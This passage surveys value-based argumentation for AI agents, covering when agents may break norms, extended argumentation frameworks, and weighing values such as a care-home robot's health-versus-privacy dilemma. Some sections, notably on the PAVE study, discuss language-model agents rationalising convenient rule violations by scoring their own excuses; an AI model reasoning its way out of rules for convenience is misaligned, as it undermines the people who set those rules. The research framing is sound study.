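*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) still uses sanctions. Agents can report each other for breaking norms, and a report may lead to a ban. A separate model checks whether the agent broke a norm. It receives the norms and the agent's recent actions, with instructions to make no assumptions about the broader context, and outputs 1 or 0. It would presumably output 1 for an ambulance driver who knocked down a bollard, even if the driver did so to reach a patient.

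In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), norms determine which actions an agent may take, and values determine which of those it prefers. Bench-Capon and Modgil would also have the agent use a ranking of the values that norms serve to decide when to break a norm.

### The ant and the father

They illustrate this with one model that fits two old stories. In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. In the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son, a son wastes his inheritance and comes home destitute, and his father takes him in and feeds him.

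Each state in the model records who is alive, how much food each agent has and whether it is summer or winter. In summer an agent can either work, which produces more food than it needs for the winter, or play. Food does not keep through the next summer, so anyone with a surplus can feast. The father has the ant's role and the son has the grasshopper's.

| Season | Choice | Result | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
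| Summer | Both work | Both have a surplus | Pleasure – for both, then + at the feast |
| Summer | Both play | Both starve in winter | Pleasure + for both, then life – for both |
| Summer | Ant works, grasshopper plays | Only the ant has food | Ant's pleasure –, grasshopper's pleasure + |
| Winter | Ant gives food | Both live, but the ant misses the feast | Grasshopper's life + |
| Winter | Ant refuses | The ant feasts and the grasshopper dies | Ant's pleasure +, grasshopper's life – |

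In winter, the ant refuses to give the grasshopper food if it ranks its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, and gives food if it ranks the grasshopper's life higher. Refusing for this reason is selfish, as is Hal's ranking of his own money above Carla's life.

The ant may have a better reason to refuse. Refusing can also promote justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming and counted on someone else's work, while giving can promote mercy. If the ant ranks justice first, it refuses without being selfish. If it moves mercy above justice and keeps its other rankings the same, it gives, as the father in the parable does.

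The result also depends on how the modeller labels the actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the ant may have enjoyed the singing all summer. The food is then payment for a service, and justice supports giving it. An ant that ranks justice first will therefore give the food under this description and refuse under the other, although its ranking is the same.

### From a single choice to a norm

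In summer, one argument favors work, which promotes life, and another favors play, which promotes pleasure. A society that ranks life above pleasure will choose work. In *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) turn this conclusion into a norm that makes work in summer obligatory, following Hare's account of how people arrive at moral rules. They add a second norm that forbids giving food in winter, because simulations suggest that norms collapse when nobody punishes violations.

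An ant that refuses to give food is now obeying a norm, while the father in the parable is breaking one. A society could allow what he does by tolerating a first offence, but its agents would then need a record of who had played before.

Once a society adopts a norm, it expects people to follow the norm without reopening the arguments that led to it. This saves effort, but the norm will sometimes apply to a case that nobody considered, such as that of someone too ill to work. Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish two ways of dealing with such cases.

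An exception stops a norm from applying in a given kind of case and leaves it in force everywhere else. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Carroll v United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police with probable cause to search a car without a warrant, since the car might be gone before they could get one. Officers may use this exception but do not have to, and a search under it does not violate the amendment.

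An agent violates a norm when no exception covers the case but the agent finds an argument from the underlying values that defeats the norm itself. If similar cases keep coming up, lawmakers can turn the violation into an exception.

A norm can also be wrong from the start, since it reflects how its adopters ranked their values. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine a community of pleasure-seekers who prefer a short, merry life and so choose to play. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* draws on research showing that people often follow norms they do not endorse, and raises the same concern about social robots. An agent that could only spot exceptions would keep following a bad norm in every ordinary case.

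### Driving on the wrong side

The same ranking of values can support obeying a norm in one situation and breaking it in another. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil show this with the British rule of driving on the left, which serves progress and safety by preventing collisions. They treat any departure from the rule as a violation, even where traffic law may make an exception.

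A car's lane is blocked by a stationary obstacle while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. Both drivers have time to stop. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

1. The driver works out what obeying the rule would cost. Continuing or slowing down means hitting the obstacle, which demotes the driver's own progress and safety. Stopping demotes only progress. Every legal option harms something that the rule is there to protect, so a violation is worth considering.
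2. There are two ways to violate the rule. Mounting the pavement endangers an unknown number of pedestrians. The result of changing lane depends on the other driver.
3. If the other driver continues or merely slows down, they crash head-on, which demotes both drivers' progress and safety. If the other driver stops, only that driver's progress suffers. If the other driver swerves, either that driver or pedestrians may be hurt.
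4. A driver who ranks safety above progress stops and obeys the rule. A driver who ranks progress first might change lane and hope that the other one stops.
5. Now suppose that there is no oncoming vehicle. Changing lane harms nothing, stopping still costs progress, and the pavement is still dangerous. The driver who ranks safety first now breaks the rule by changing lane.

The ranking matters at step 4 but not at step 5, where changing lane is at least as good as every other option on every value because the model has no value for obeying the law as such. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggested adding respect for the law to Hal's values, and a designer could do the same for the car. If the car ranked respect for the law above progress, it would wait behind a parked van until somebody moved it. If it ranked progress higher, it might break any rule that slowed it down when it saw no danger. A designer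 who wants the car to pass the van and still stop at an empty junction needs either more values or a way to represent how much progress is at stake.

The ranking sometimes has to settle a harder case. Suppose the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for a summer of singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant can keep its promise and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve. Bench-Capon and Modgil think either choice is defensible. They cite Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need with no other remedy may take someone else's property. They note that this would also allow the grasshopper to steal from the ant.

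### Three ethical theories as designs

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2020) compares agents designed according to each of the three main approaches to ethics. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, duty-based (deontological) ethics by whether they follow the right rules, and virtue ethics by the character they show. The designer does the ethical thinking, and the agents only have to behave as an ethical person would.

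Bench-Capon found few existing agents based on virtue ethics, so he proposed his own design, which uses value-based argumentation. He describes virtues and vices as preferences, much as in Hal's case, but here the preferences are between needs. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher needs above someone else's more basic ones, and altruistic if it does the reverse.

| | Consequentialist | Duty-based | Virtue-based |
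|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses | Searches ahead for the outcome with the best score | Follows the designer's rules | Evaluates arguments under a ranking without vices |
| Summer | Works, because playing risks starvation | Works, because the rules forbid play | Works, because playing is reckless or selfish |
| Winter | Refuses sooner or later, so that the norm survives | Refuses, unless the player had a permitted reason | Refuses out of justice, or gives once out of tolerance |
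| Suits | Large, well-defined problems such as chess | Small, closed systems | Open situations with missing information |

A consequentialist who counted only pleasure would favour play in the summer, and Bench-Capon admits that no one thinks less of Achilles for choosing glory and an early death. Bench-Capon reaches the expected answer, which is not to play, by giving basic needs such as food priority over higher ones.

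The designs differ more when the agent's model of the world is wrong. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun. A consequentialist ant that does not know this refuses to feed her and gets shot. Its choice was a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one. A duty-based ant also gets shot, but by its own standard it did the right thing. The virtue-based ant can add her threat to its arguments, rank its life above a feast, and hand over the food. But she may be bluffing, so an agent that accepts arguments from others has to judge whom to believe.

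Bench-Capon also prefers the virtue-based agent's excuses. Suppose a chess program's team needs a win, but the program can either force a draw or play on and lose unless its opponent makes a mistake. A consequentialist program built for single games takes the draw, and its only excuse is that it maximised its score. A virtue-based program could be told about the team. If it still took the draw, its reasons would show that it put its own record above the team's.

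Bench-Capon compares the designs by reasoning about examples and did not test them against each other. His design's advantage in the gun example comes from accepting new information and has little to do with virtue. A consequentialist program that could update its map would hand over the food too, though Bench-Capon thinks such adaptability is hard to build. He concedes that his design is "somewhat like consequentialism". The main difference is that its preferences are explicit, whereas in a scoring function they may be hard to pick out among many other criteria.

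### Excuses and rationalisations

An agent that can justify breaking a rule may also find a justification when breaking it is merely convenient. Hare came to worry that people under stress tend to "cook" their moral reasoning, bending it in their own favour. Bench-Capon replies that artificial agents should not be vulnerable to stress and so should not cook their reasoning. The designer also sets his agents' ranking of values, so they cannot adjust it to suit themselves.

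But the ant can excuse its feast without stress or a new ranking, simply by calling the refusal justice. A program cannot do this if its designer has fixed in advance which actions promote which values. An agent that describes its own situation, as language models often do, can.

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on pedestrians run by language models in a simulated town. Before breaking a rule, an agent had to judge whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation was as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would work. The model turned this judgement into a score, and if the score was below the agent's threshold, the agent had to comply.

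With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agents with the new design crossed against a red light while escaping a fire at a rate of 81%. The rate for ordinary agents was 12%, and many of them queued at the light. In another test, agents who were fifteen minutes late for a meeting saw other people jaywalk. They jaywalked too at a rate of 4% with the check and 39% when the researchers removed it, compared with 58% for ordinary agents. Removing the check also raised violations of unrelated rules during the fire from 2% to 21%.

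So a separate test of necessity restrains convenient rule-breaking, at least in clear cases. But the model trying to cross the road also scores its own excuse, and each agent's threshold depends on its assigned personality, so a risk-taker has a lower threshold. Yehia and colleagues did not test disputed emergencies or authorities who disagree, but they placed traffic officers at some junctions. The agents obeyed the officers 94% of the time, even when the agents' own scores would have allowed a violation. This deference protects against bad excuses, but it would also lead an agent to obey an officer who was wrong.

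A different objection is that values such as life and liberty do not apply to software. Bench-Capon and Modgil agree, because a program's life is worth little when anyone can copy the program, and a program feels no pleasure or pain. They therefore treat agents as proxies with the values of the people they represent. Bench-Capon later answered that software agents should respect human needs, and perhaps adopt them as their own.

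Treating the agent as a proxy for a person works for a car with a passenger, since the car's "own safety" is the passenger's. If the car is empty, "own safety" covers only the vehicle, and a ranking that reasonably put a passenger's safety above another driver's progress would now put the vehicle's safety above it too. The care-home robot is a harder case because it might represent the resident, her daughter or the home. Appealing to human needs doesn't settle the robot's problem either. Health and privacy are both the resident's own needs, so the test for selfishness does not apply, and putting basic needs first would make the robot report every dangerous fall, regardless of her wishes.

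## Can the ranking of values itself be argued about?

Suppose the home ranks health above privacy, so the robot tells the daughter about the fall. The resident might object to the ranking, since the health and the privacy at stake are both hers. A VAF has no place for this objection, because the ranking comes from the audience and is not one of the arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Metalevel Argumentation*, compare a VAF's audiences to oracles, since nobody can debate the merits of belonging to one audience over another. They also quote Searle, who held that preferences are "typically the product of practical reasoning", so practical reasoning cannot always presuppose them.

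### Attacks on attacks

Modgil's solution, first published in 2007, is to let an argument attack an attack. An extended argumentation framework has three parts, (Args, R, D):

- Args is a set of arguments.
- R is a set of attacks between arguments, as in Dung's theory.
- D is a set of pairs (C, (A, B)), each meaning that argument C attacks the attack from A on B.

If an argument C attacks the attack from A on B, C is a reason to think B stronger than A. That reason may be a value, the reliability of a source or anything else. If another argument C′ attacks the attack from B on A, C and C′ must attack each other. Otherwise, a smart home could accept both that health matters more than privacy and that privacy matters more than health.

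The robot's case now has five arguments.

- Tell and Silence attack each other, as before.
- Health-first ("health matters more here") attacks the attack from Silence on Tell.
- Privacy-first ("privacy matters more here") attacks the attack from Tell on Silence.
- Wishes ("when she moved in, she asked in writing that we keep her falls from her family unless her life is in danger") attacks the attack from Health-first on Privacy-first.

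The condition makes Health-first and Privacy-first attack each other. Without Wishes there are two preferred extensions, {Health-first, Tell} and {Privacy-first, Silence}, which match the two homes of the earlier sections. With Wishes there is only one, {Wishes, Privacy-first, Silence}, and the robot keeps the secret. Wishes is a reason for ranking privacy above health in this case. In a VAF, it could only be another reason against telling, perhaps with the value autonomy, and the home would then also have to rank autonomy.

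To get this result, Modgil has to adjust Dung's definitions so that whether an attack succeeds depends on which arguments one has accepted. A defeats B relative to a set S if A attacks B and nothing in S attacks that attack. S can contain both an argument and its attacker only if the attack runs one way and a member of S attacks that attack. So a set can contain both Tell and Breach, as in a VAF, but only if it also contains an argument that attacks Breach's attack on Tell, such as "her health matters more than this confidence". No set can contain both Tell and Silence, because they attack each other.

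The third change is that a set must also protect the defeats it uses to defend its members. Suppose the only arguments are Tell, Silence and Privacy-first. In Dung's theory, Tell could defend itself by attacking Silence back. Here Privacy-first attacks that counterattack, so {Tell} is not admissible. To defend Tell this way, a set would also need an argument that defeats Privacy-first. If a further argument attacks this second defeat, the set must defeat that argument too. Modgil calls a collection of defeats that meets every such challenge a reinstatement set. An argument is acceptable with respect to S if S defeats each of its defeaters and has a reinstatement set for each defeat it uses to do so.

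This is more complicated than Dung's test, but *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon) proves that a computer can still carry it out quickly. The paper also notes that in an extended framework, an argument that is acceptable with respect to a set may stop being acceptable when the set grows, because a new member can attack the counterattack on which the argument relied. In Dung's theory, the argument would stay acceptable.

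### Rankings as arguments

The side effect disappears if the modeller sorts the arguments into levels. In a hierarchical framework, an argument can attack other arguments only on its own level, and can target attacks only on the level directly below. Tell and Silence are on the first level, Health-first and Privacy-first on the second, and Wishes on the third.

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, show that any VAF fits this pattern. The second level has an argument for each way of preferring one value to another. For example, "health over privacy" attacks every attack from a privacy argument on a health argument. The third level has one argument for the audience. With ten values, there are 90 preference arguments, but including every possible audience would add millions more.

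In this translation, a preference applies throughout the framework. Health-first is limited by the word "here", so it attacks only a single attack. Extended frameworks allow both kinds of preference, so a home can put health first after a blow to the head and privacy first after a stumble. This is useful, but a modeller who writes a separate preference for each conflict can favour any argument, which removes the safeguard of having few values.

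Once audiences are arguments, people can attack them. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's example, a debate about fox hunting sets human enjoyment against animal welfare. Opponents of hunting may argue that no rational person could promote enjoyment at the expense of animal welfare. This argument attacks every audience that ranks enjoyment higher, and supporters of hunting can attack it in turn. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) point out in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* that exceptions to norms fit the same pattern. The rule against searching without a warrant attacks the argument for searching a car, and the risk that someone will drive the car away attacks that attack.

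### Back to an ordinary framework

Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn a hierarchical framework with finitely many levels into an ordinary Dung framework. They treat statements about arguments as arguments. For each argument A there are two statements, "A holds" and "A fails", and for each attack from A on B there is a third, "A defeats B". These attack each other in a fixed way:

- "A defeats B" attacks "B holds".
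- "A fails" attacks "A defeats B".
- "A holds" attacks "A fails".

In the simpler of their two versions, an argument that attacked A's attack on B now attacks the statement "A defeats B". All the attacks are then between arguments, so Dung's construction of the grounded extension works as usual, taking five rounds for the robot.

| Round | Newly accepted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishes holds | Nothing attacks it |
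| 2 | Privacy-first holds | Wishes removes "Health-first defeats Privacy-first" |
| 3 | Silence holds; Privacy-first defeats Health-first | Privacy-first removes "Tell defeats Silence" and "Privacy-first fails" |
| 4 | Silence defeats Tell; Health-first fails | "Health-first holds" and "Silence fails" are both gone |
| 5 | Tell fails | "Silence defeats Tell" removes "Tell holds" |

Rewriting the framework lets us apply software and proofs written for Dung's theory to disputes about values. If the rewritten framework includes every audience, an argument is objectively acceptable exactly when the statement that the argument holds is in every preferred extension.

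The rewriting also improves the games in which one player defends a claim and another attacks it. Take the bedroom example, in which Risk attacks Door, Camera attacks Risk and Door attacks Camera. Door is acceptable under both rankings. In an earlier game, however, a player who defended Door could not use Camera against Risk, because Door attacks Camera, and so had to claim that privacy outranks health. After the rewriting, the game can go like this:

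1. The defender states Door, and the challenger answers "Risk defeats Door".
2. The defender claims that privacy outranks health. The challenger's only reply is that health outranks privacy.
3. The defender withdraws the claim and argues instead that Risk fails because Camera defeats it.
4. The challenger needs "Door defeats Camera" but cannot use it, having just said that health outranks privacy.

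The defender wins without committing to any ranking, so a manager could persuade the daughter that the door should be shut and never tell her which value the home puts first.

The rewritten framework also allows preferences to come from different kinds of evidence. Modgil and Bench-Capon give a medical example in which a doctor chooses between aspirin and clopidogrel, two drugs that prevent blood clots. The arguments for both drugs serve health, so no ranking of values can decide between them, but a clinical trial showing that clopidogrel works better provides a preference. Clopidogrel is also expensive, but this objection fails for an audience that ranks health above cost. The framework evaluates the trial and the ranking together, although they are different sorts of reason and may be expressed in different logics. Modgil and Prakken, in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended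 Argumentation Frameworks*, extend the approach to arguments with internal structure.

The rewriting can give a different answer when a framework has no levels. Suppose someone words Tell as "inform the daughter, because health matters more than any confidence". Breach attacks Tell, and Tell attacks that attack. In Modgil's original framework, the only preferred extension accepts both arguments, so Tell's own claim about which value matters more is enough to override the objection. The rewritten version has two preferred extensions, and Tell fails in one of them. Modgil and Bench-Capon compare this kind of self-reference to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). They consider strictly separating levels more restrictive than necessary, but the restriction is useful for a robot that writes its own arguments because it prevents an argument from being used to establish its own importance.

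### Does the action serve the value at all?

People can agree that health comes first and still disagree about whether telling the daughter serves it. The resident may say that she will hide her next fall if the robot reports this one. In a VAF, the modeller has already assigned the value health to Tell, so her point can only be added as another argument against telling.

Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, proposes a way to dispute the link between an action and a value. He translates VAFs into DefLog, a logical language in which one statement can support or attack another, and people can support or attack those connections too. The resident can then attack the claim "Tell supports health", and the daughter can support it by pointing out that she knows her mother's medical history. An action can also support or attack several values, whereas a VAF gives each argument only one.

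Verheij's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A laissez-faire liberal would say it harms the free housing market by inflating prices. The VVD, the liberal party one might expect to hold this view, long opposed phasing the deduction out. The main reason seems to have been that the deduction softens high tax rates for people with higher incomes. In Verheij's diagram, the deduction attacks the value of a free market and supports the value of low taxes. The VVD's preference for low taxes attacks the link from the deduction to the free market.

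That last step is doubtful. If the deduction inflates prices, it does so whatever the VVD prefers, and the preference shows only that the party accepts the harm. Letting a preference cancel the claim that a policy harms a value is close to the wishful thinking that value-based argumentation is meant to prevent. It would be safer for the preference to attack the step from "this harms the free market" to "so we should abolish it".

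The translation also has a gap, because the rule that a preference for health protects Tell from Silence is separate from the claim that Tell supports health. If the resident refutes that claim, the protection remains unless the modeller makes it depend on the claim. Verheij left it to future work to prove formally that the translation matches VAFs.

### When the reasons for the ranking conflict

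Suppose the daughter replies that her mother wrote her instructions two years ago, before her blackouts began, and that the home should follow last week's medical assessment, which advises involving the family. This argument, Assessment, attacks Privacy-first's attack on Health-first. Wishes and Assessment must then attack each other. There are again two preferred extensions, {Wishes, Privacy-first, Silence} and {Assessment, Health-first, Tell}, so the home has the same dilemma two levels up.

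The agent could add a fourth level to compare the two reasons, as Modgil and Bench-Capon suggest for comparing audiences, but a tie there would lead to the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes two ways a regress can count against a theory, by revealing some other fault or by being objectionable in itself. The second complaint is weak here because a new level appears only when somebody challenges the last one, and people eventually run out of challenges. The first is more serious because each level can contain the same sort of unresolved choice as the one below, so the method cannot guarantee that argument will settle a ranking.

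Modgil and Bench-Capon end the regress of arguments about rankings by definition. Their rewriting requires a top level, where no argument attacks an attack. Every attack at that level succeeds, so a tie there produces a tie at every level below. The definition does not determine where the top level should be or what belongs in it.

Facts sometimes settle the matter. If the written instructions turn out to belong to another resident, Wishes is defeated and Assessment wins. But the definition of an extended framework allows attacks on a factual argument's attack, so the modeller has to carry over the VAF's rule that no value outranks fact. And if the instructions are genuine and the assessment is accurate, there may be no other relevant fact.

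Even a dispute about facts can become a dispute about how to rank the arguments. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's main example, one person expects a dry day in London because of the BBC's forecast, and another expects rain because of CNN's. The first says the BBC is more trustworthy. The second answers that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a more rational guide than instinct. The example ends there, but someone who distrusts statistics would continue the argument. The philosopher Melchior discusses a regress of this kind, which arises when people fundamentally disagree about which arguments are rational. In the forecast example, the two people can at least settle their original dispute by waiting to see whether it rains.

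Precedent can end a dispute by limiting who may reopen it. After *Pierson v Post*, a lawyer could cite the case against anyone who later preferred useful activity to clear law. Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Modelling Judicial Context in Argumentation Frameworks*, note that a judge may prefer one argument and still not be free to follow it. Binding judges to precedent brings consistency, but the first ranking may have been a mistake, and courts do change their minds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote Justice Marshall's remark, in a 1972 death penalty case, that precedent "would bow to changing values".

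An agreed procedure can end a dispute without showing that either side was wrong. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that appeal courts usually have an odd number of judges so that a vote produces a result, while the minority still publishes its reasons. They justify the result by arguing that the majority of a properly appointed court should reflect its society's prevailing values. A care home could agree with each resident, on arrival, that her written instructions apply until she changes them or a doctor finds that she can no longer decide for herself. A resident's daughter could still ask why that procedure is the right one, but the home could answer that her mother accepted it before anyone knew whom it would favour.

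Without such a procedure, somebody has to choose. In the rewritten framework, choosing one audience at the top settles every preference below it, so the night manager would have to make only one decision, and the home could record who made it. Until someone chooses, the robot says nothing to the daughter, which is the action Silence supports, so waiting is not neutral. The home therefore needs a rule for what the robot does in a tie, and that rule also favours one of the two values.

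## What if an action serves a value only a little?

Suppose the home has settled the dispute over its ranking and put health first. The resident then stumbles, and the robot scores the effects of telling her daughter on scales from 0 to 1. Telling the daughter would raise health by 0.01 and lower privacy by 0.9. Because health ranks first, the robot tells her, and it would still do so if the gain were 0.0001.

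With weights, the robot multiplies each effect on a value by that value's weight and adds the results. If health counts w times as much as privacy, telling is worth 0.01w – 0.9, which is positive only if w is above 90. A household that counts health ten times as much as privacy would rank health first, but its robot would not tell in this case.

The 0.01 may include a probability. Suppose a prompt examination promotes health by 0.5 if the resident is bleeding inside her skull, and the chance of that after a stumble is one in fifty. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If she is on blood thinners and hits her head, the chance might be one in five, which raises the expected gain to 0.1. Telling the daughter is then worthwhile if health counts more than nine times as much as privacy. With a weight of ten, the robot stays silent after the stumble and tells the daughter after the blow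 to the head, whereas a ranking of the two values would make it act the same way in both cases.

A modeller can reduce the problem within a VAF by treating small effects as neutral, so that Tell never arises after a stumble. But a gain just above the cut-off still outranks any loss of privacy, while one just below it counts for nothing. Some researchers have therefore let actions promote values by degrees. Morgan and Wyner's review of 57 papers, *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, cites eight that do so.

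### A ranking as a steep set of weights

Weights can reproduce a ranking if they are far enough apart. Suppose the robot records effects in steps of 0.01, and no action changes any value by more than 1. If health counts 101 times as much as privacy, the smallest gain in health is worth 1.01 and outweighs the largest loss of privacy, worth 1. If the home adds convenience as a third value, weights of 1, 101 and 10,201 have the same effect, with health weighted highest. The smallest gain in health is worth 102.01, and the largest losses of privacy and convenience together come to 102.

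If gains in health can be arbitrarily small, no weight on health is large enough to make it always outweigh privacy. Whatever weight w the home gives to health, a complete loss of privacy outweighs any health gain smaller than 1/w. Someone who ranks health above privacy without exception must accept that even the tiniest gain in health justifies any loss of privacy. Most people who say that health matters more probably mean only that it usually does.

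If two actions serve health equally well, weights can still separate them by their effect on privacy. A VAF may rule out neither, as with speed cameras and education when life was ranked first.

### Arguments that serve several values

Some arguments serve more than one value, as Pay did in the case of Hal and Carla. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote any number of values, so a ranking of the values no longer determines which argument is stronger.

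Suppose the robot has a third option, Call ("call the night nurse instead of the daughter"), which serves both health and privacy. Tell and Call are now arguments for health, while Silence and Call are arguments for privacy. Kaci and van der Torre distinguish three things that "health over privacy" could mean:

- Every argument for health beats every argument for privacy. This is impossible here, because Call would have to beat itself.
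- The best argument for health beats every argument for privacy. Kaci and van der Torre then place each argument as high as this allows, which puts Tell above both Call and Silence.
- Every argument for health beats the worst argument for privacy. They then place each argument as low as this allows, which puts Tell and Call level, above Silence.

If all three arguments attack each other, the robot either tells the daughter or faces a tie between telling her and calling the nurse. Neither method puts Call first, although Call serves health as Tell does and also protects privacy. The home could add a preference for Call by hand. The approach needs no numbers, but it has no general way to count a second value in an argument's favor.

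Baroni, Fellin and colleagues (2024), in *A Vector-Based Extension of Value-Based Argumentation for Public Interest Communication*, use numbers instead. Each argument has a vector, a list of numbers from 0 to 1 that record how strongly it relies on each of n values. Each audience has a similar list of how important the values are to it. An argument's impact on the audience is

√( (1/n) × the sum over all values of (importance × reliance)² ).

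An attack succeeds if the attacker's impact is at least as great as the target's. Suppose an audience gives health an importance of 1 and privacy 0.1. After the stumble, Tell has an impact of √(0.01² / 2), or about 0.007, and Silence has an impact of √(0.09² / 2), or about 0.064, so Silence wins. Tell would win only if health were more than ninety times as important as privacy, which is the same threshold as with plain weights.

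The vectors do not show whether an argument presents an action as good or bad for a value. In an example about a campaign for a greener diet, Baroni and colleagues give the same vector to the claim that the diet reduces chronic disease and to the objection that veganism may be unhealthy, because both rely on the same values. Negative numbers would not help, since squaring removes the sign.

### Do small reasons add up?

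Suppose that, after weighting, telling the daughter would gain 0.7 on health but lose 0.4 each on privacy, dignity and the resident's trust in the staff. In a VAF that ranks health first, the robot tells her. Each objection fails separately because its value ranks below health, so adding more objections of this kind would not change the result. Other methods combine the objections in different ways.

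| Method | Combined objections | Result against 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the strongest | 0.4 | Tell |
| Baroni and colleagues' formula, with the objections merged into one argument | 0.69 (leaving out the shared factor 1/n) | Tell, narrowly |
| Add them | 1.2 | Stay silent |

In *Admissibility in Strength-based Argumentation* (2022), arguments that attack the same target can combine their strengths, and they defeat it if the total is at least equal to its strength. On a whole-number scale, two objections of strength 4 would defeat Tell at strength 7. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) includes a method that counts only the strongest attacker. Each argument's score is its initial weight divided by one plus its strongest attacker's score. If Tell has an initial weight of 0.7 and each objection scores 0.4, Tell scores 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5 whether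 it faces one objection or all three. Another method, in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025), gives the number of attackers priority over their quality.

*On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows that a simple form of accumulation, which counts arguments, fits within Dung's theory. This partly answers some theorists who have argued that reasons cannot accumulate in the theory at all.

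Whether to add reasons together or count only the strongest depends on whether they are independent. If the resident minds the loss of dignity only because it is a loss of privacy, adding both objections counts the same harm twice. Adding would also let a modeller defeat any argument by splitting an objection into enough pieces. Counting only the strongest objection avoids this, but it lets the robot impose any number of separate small harms for one larger benefit. Someone who knows the resident has to judge which reasons overlap.

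### Probabilities and prices

In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon define an outcome's utility as its weighted gains minus its weighted losses. They calculate an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of the outcome the agent wants by its probability and assigning all the remaining probability to the worst alternative. This gives a lower bound that can be very pessimistic. Suppose the daughter would call a doctor half the time, do nothing 49% of the time, and move her mother to another home against her will 1% of the time. The formula gives the forced move a 50% chance.

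Atkinson and Bench-Capon then use the results as arguments that people can challenge. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They measure gains relative to 1, the least a player can get by defecting. The table shows a player's utilities when the other player cooperates or defects.

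| What the player values | Cooperating | Defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 2 or –1 | 4 or 0 | Defect |
| Also the other's money, at half weight | 3 or 1 | 3.5 or 0 | Cooperate if the other's chance of cooperating is below two-thirds |
| Also avoiding guilt at betraying a cooperator, at full weight | 3 or 1 | 2.5 or 0 | Cooperate |

An adviser can now tell a player who values both players' money equally to cooperate, because that has the higher expected utility whatever the other player does. If the player objects that this overvalues the other's money, the adviser can reply that the advice still holds if the other's money counts 70% as much as the player's own, or any fraction above two-thirds. At half weight, the better choice depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate, so the adviser and player can discuss that instead. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list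 further challenges, such as whether the player has left out a relevant value.

This makes a weight easier to dispute than the bare score of 0.62 in the first section. The robot's makers could say that telling the daughter after a stumble is right if health counts more than ninety times as much as privacy, and the resident could answer that nobody values health that highly. But the method requires the agent to measure every value in units of one of them. A player's own money is a natural unit in a game about money, but a care home has no obvious unit for both health and privacy.

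### Degrees without a common unit

One way to avoid such a unit is to rank whole situations. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, uses a list of mutually exclusive cases, ranked from most to least preferred. A conclusion follows presumptively from some premises if it holds in at least one of the most preferred cases that fit them. A home could rank its cases like this:

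1. a minor fall, and the robot stays silent
2. a head injury, and the robot tells the daughter
3. a minor fall, and the robot tells the daughter
4. a head injury, and the robot stays silent.

If the robot knows only that the resident fell, the first case is the best, so it stays silent. If it learns that she has a head injury, only the second and fourth cases fit, so it tells the daughter.

Verheij developed the model to connect comparisons with numbers in reasoning about evidence. Any numbers that keep the cases in the same order, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, give the same conclusions. With evidence, the numbers can be probabilities, but here they would show how much the home prefers each case. The robot would still need separate numbers for how likely each case is. The home itself must also weigh health against privacy when it ranks the cases, and every new detail adds more cases to rank.

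*Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) uses minimum scores in ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments from premises and rules. Each agent scores a proposition on each value and argues from it only if every score reaches the agent's minimum for that value. In the paper's example, one agent requires at least 2 on the first value and 1 on the second, scores a proposition 3 and 2, and uses it. Another agent requires 1 and 3, scores the same proposition 2 and 2, and rejects it. The second agent then adds the proposition's negation to its premises so that it can argue against anyone who relies on the proposition.

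Minimum scores do not allow trade-offs. If the robot requires at least 1 on privacy and "tell the daughter" scores 0, it will not argue for telling her even after a head injury. Falling short on any one value rules out an action, whereas a ranking lets the highest value override all the others.

Adding the negation makes sense for a proposal, but an agent that could also add the negation of "the resident fell" would be denying a fact because it disliked it. Wallner and colleagues prevent this for premises that the modeller has marked as certain, so the result depends on that label, much as a VAF depends on the label "fact". Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build their framework for moral decisions on the same minimum scores.

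*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) ranks the states of observable features, such as how much water a garden sprinkler uses. If two features affect the same value, a modeller can rank a state of one against a state of the other. For the resident's wellbeing, the home could rank "head injury treated" above "confidence kept", and "confidence kept" above "bruise treated". This gives the same decisions as a weight of ten, without numbers. The home can leave a pair unranked if it thinks no common measure applies. But it has to write out the comparisons, and it cannot use them to add up small effects or account for probabilities.

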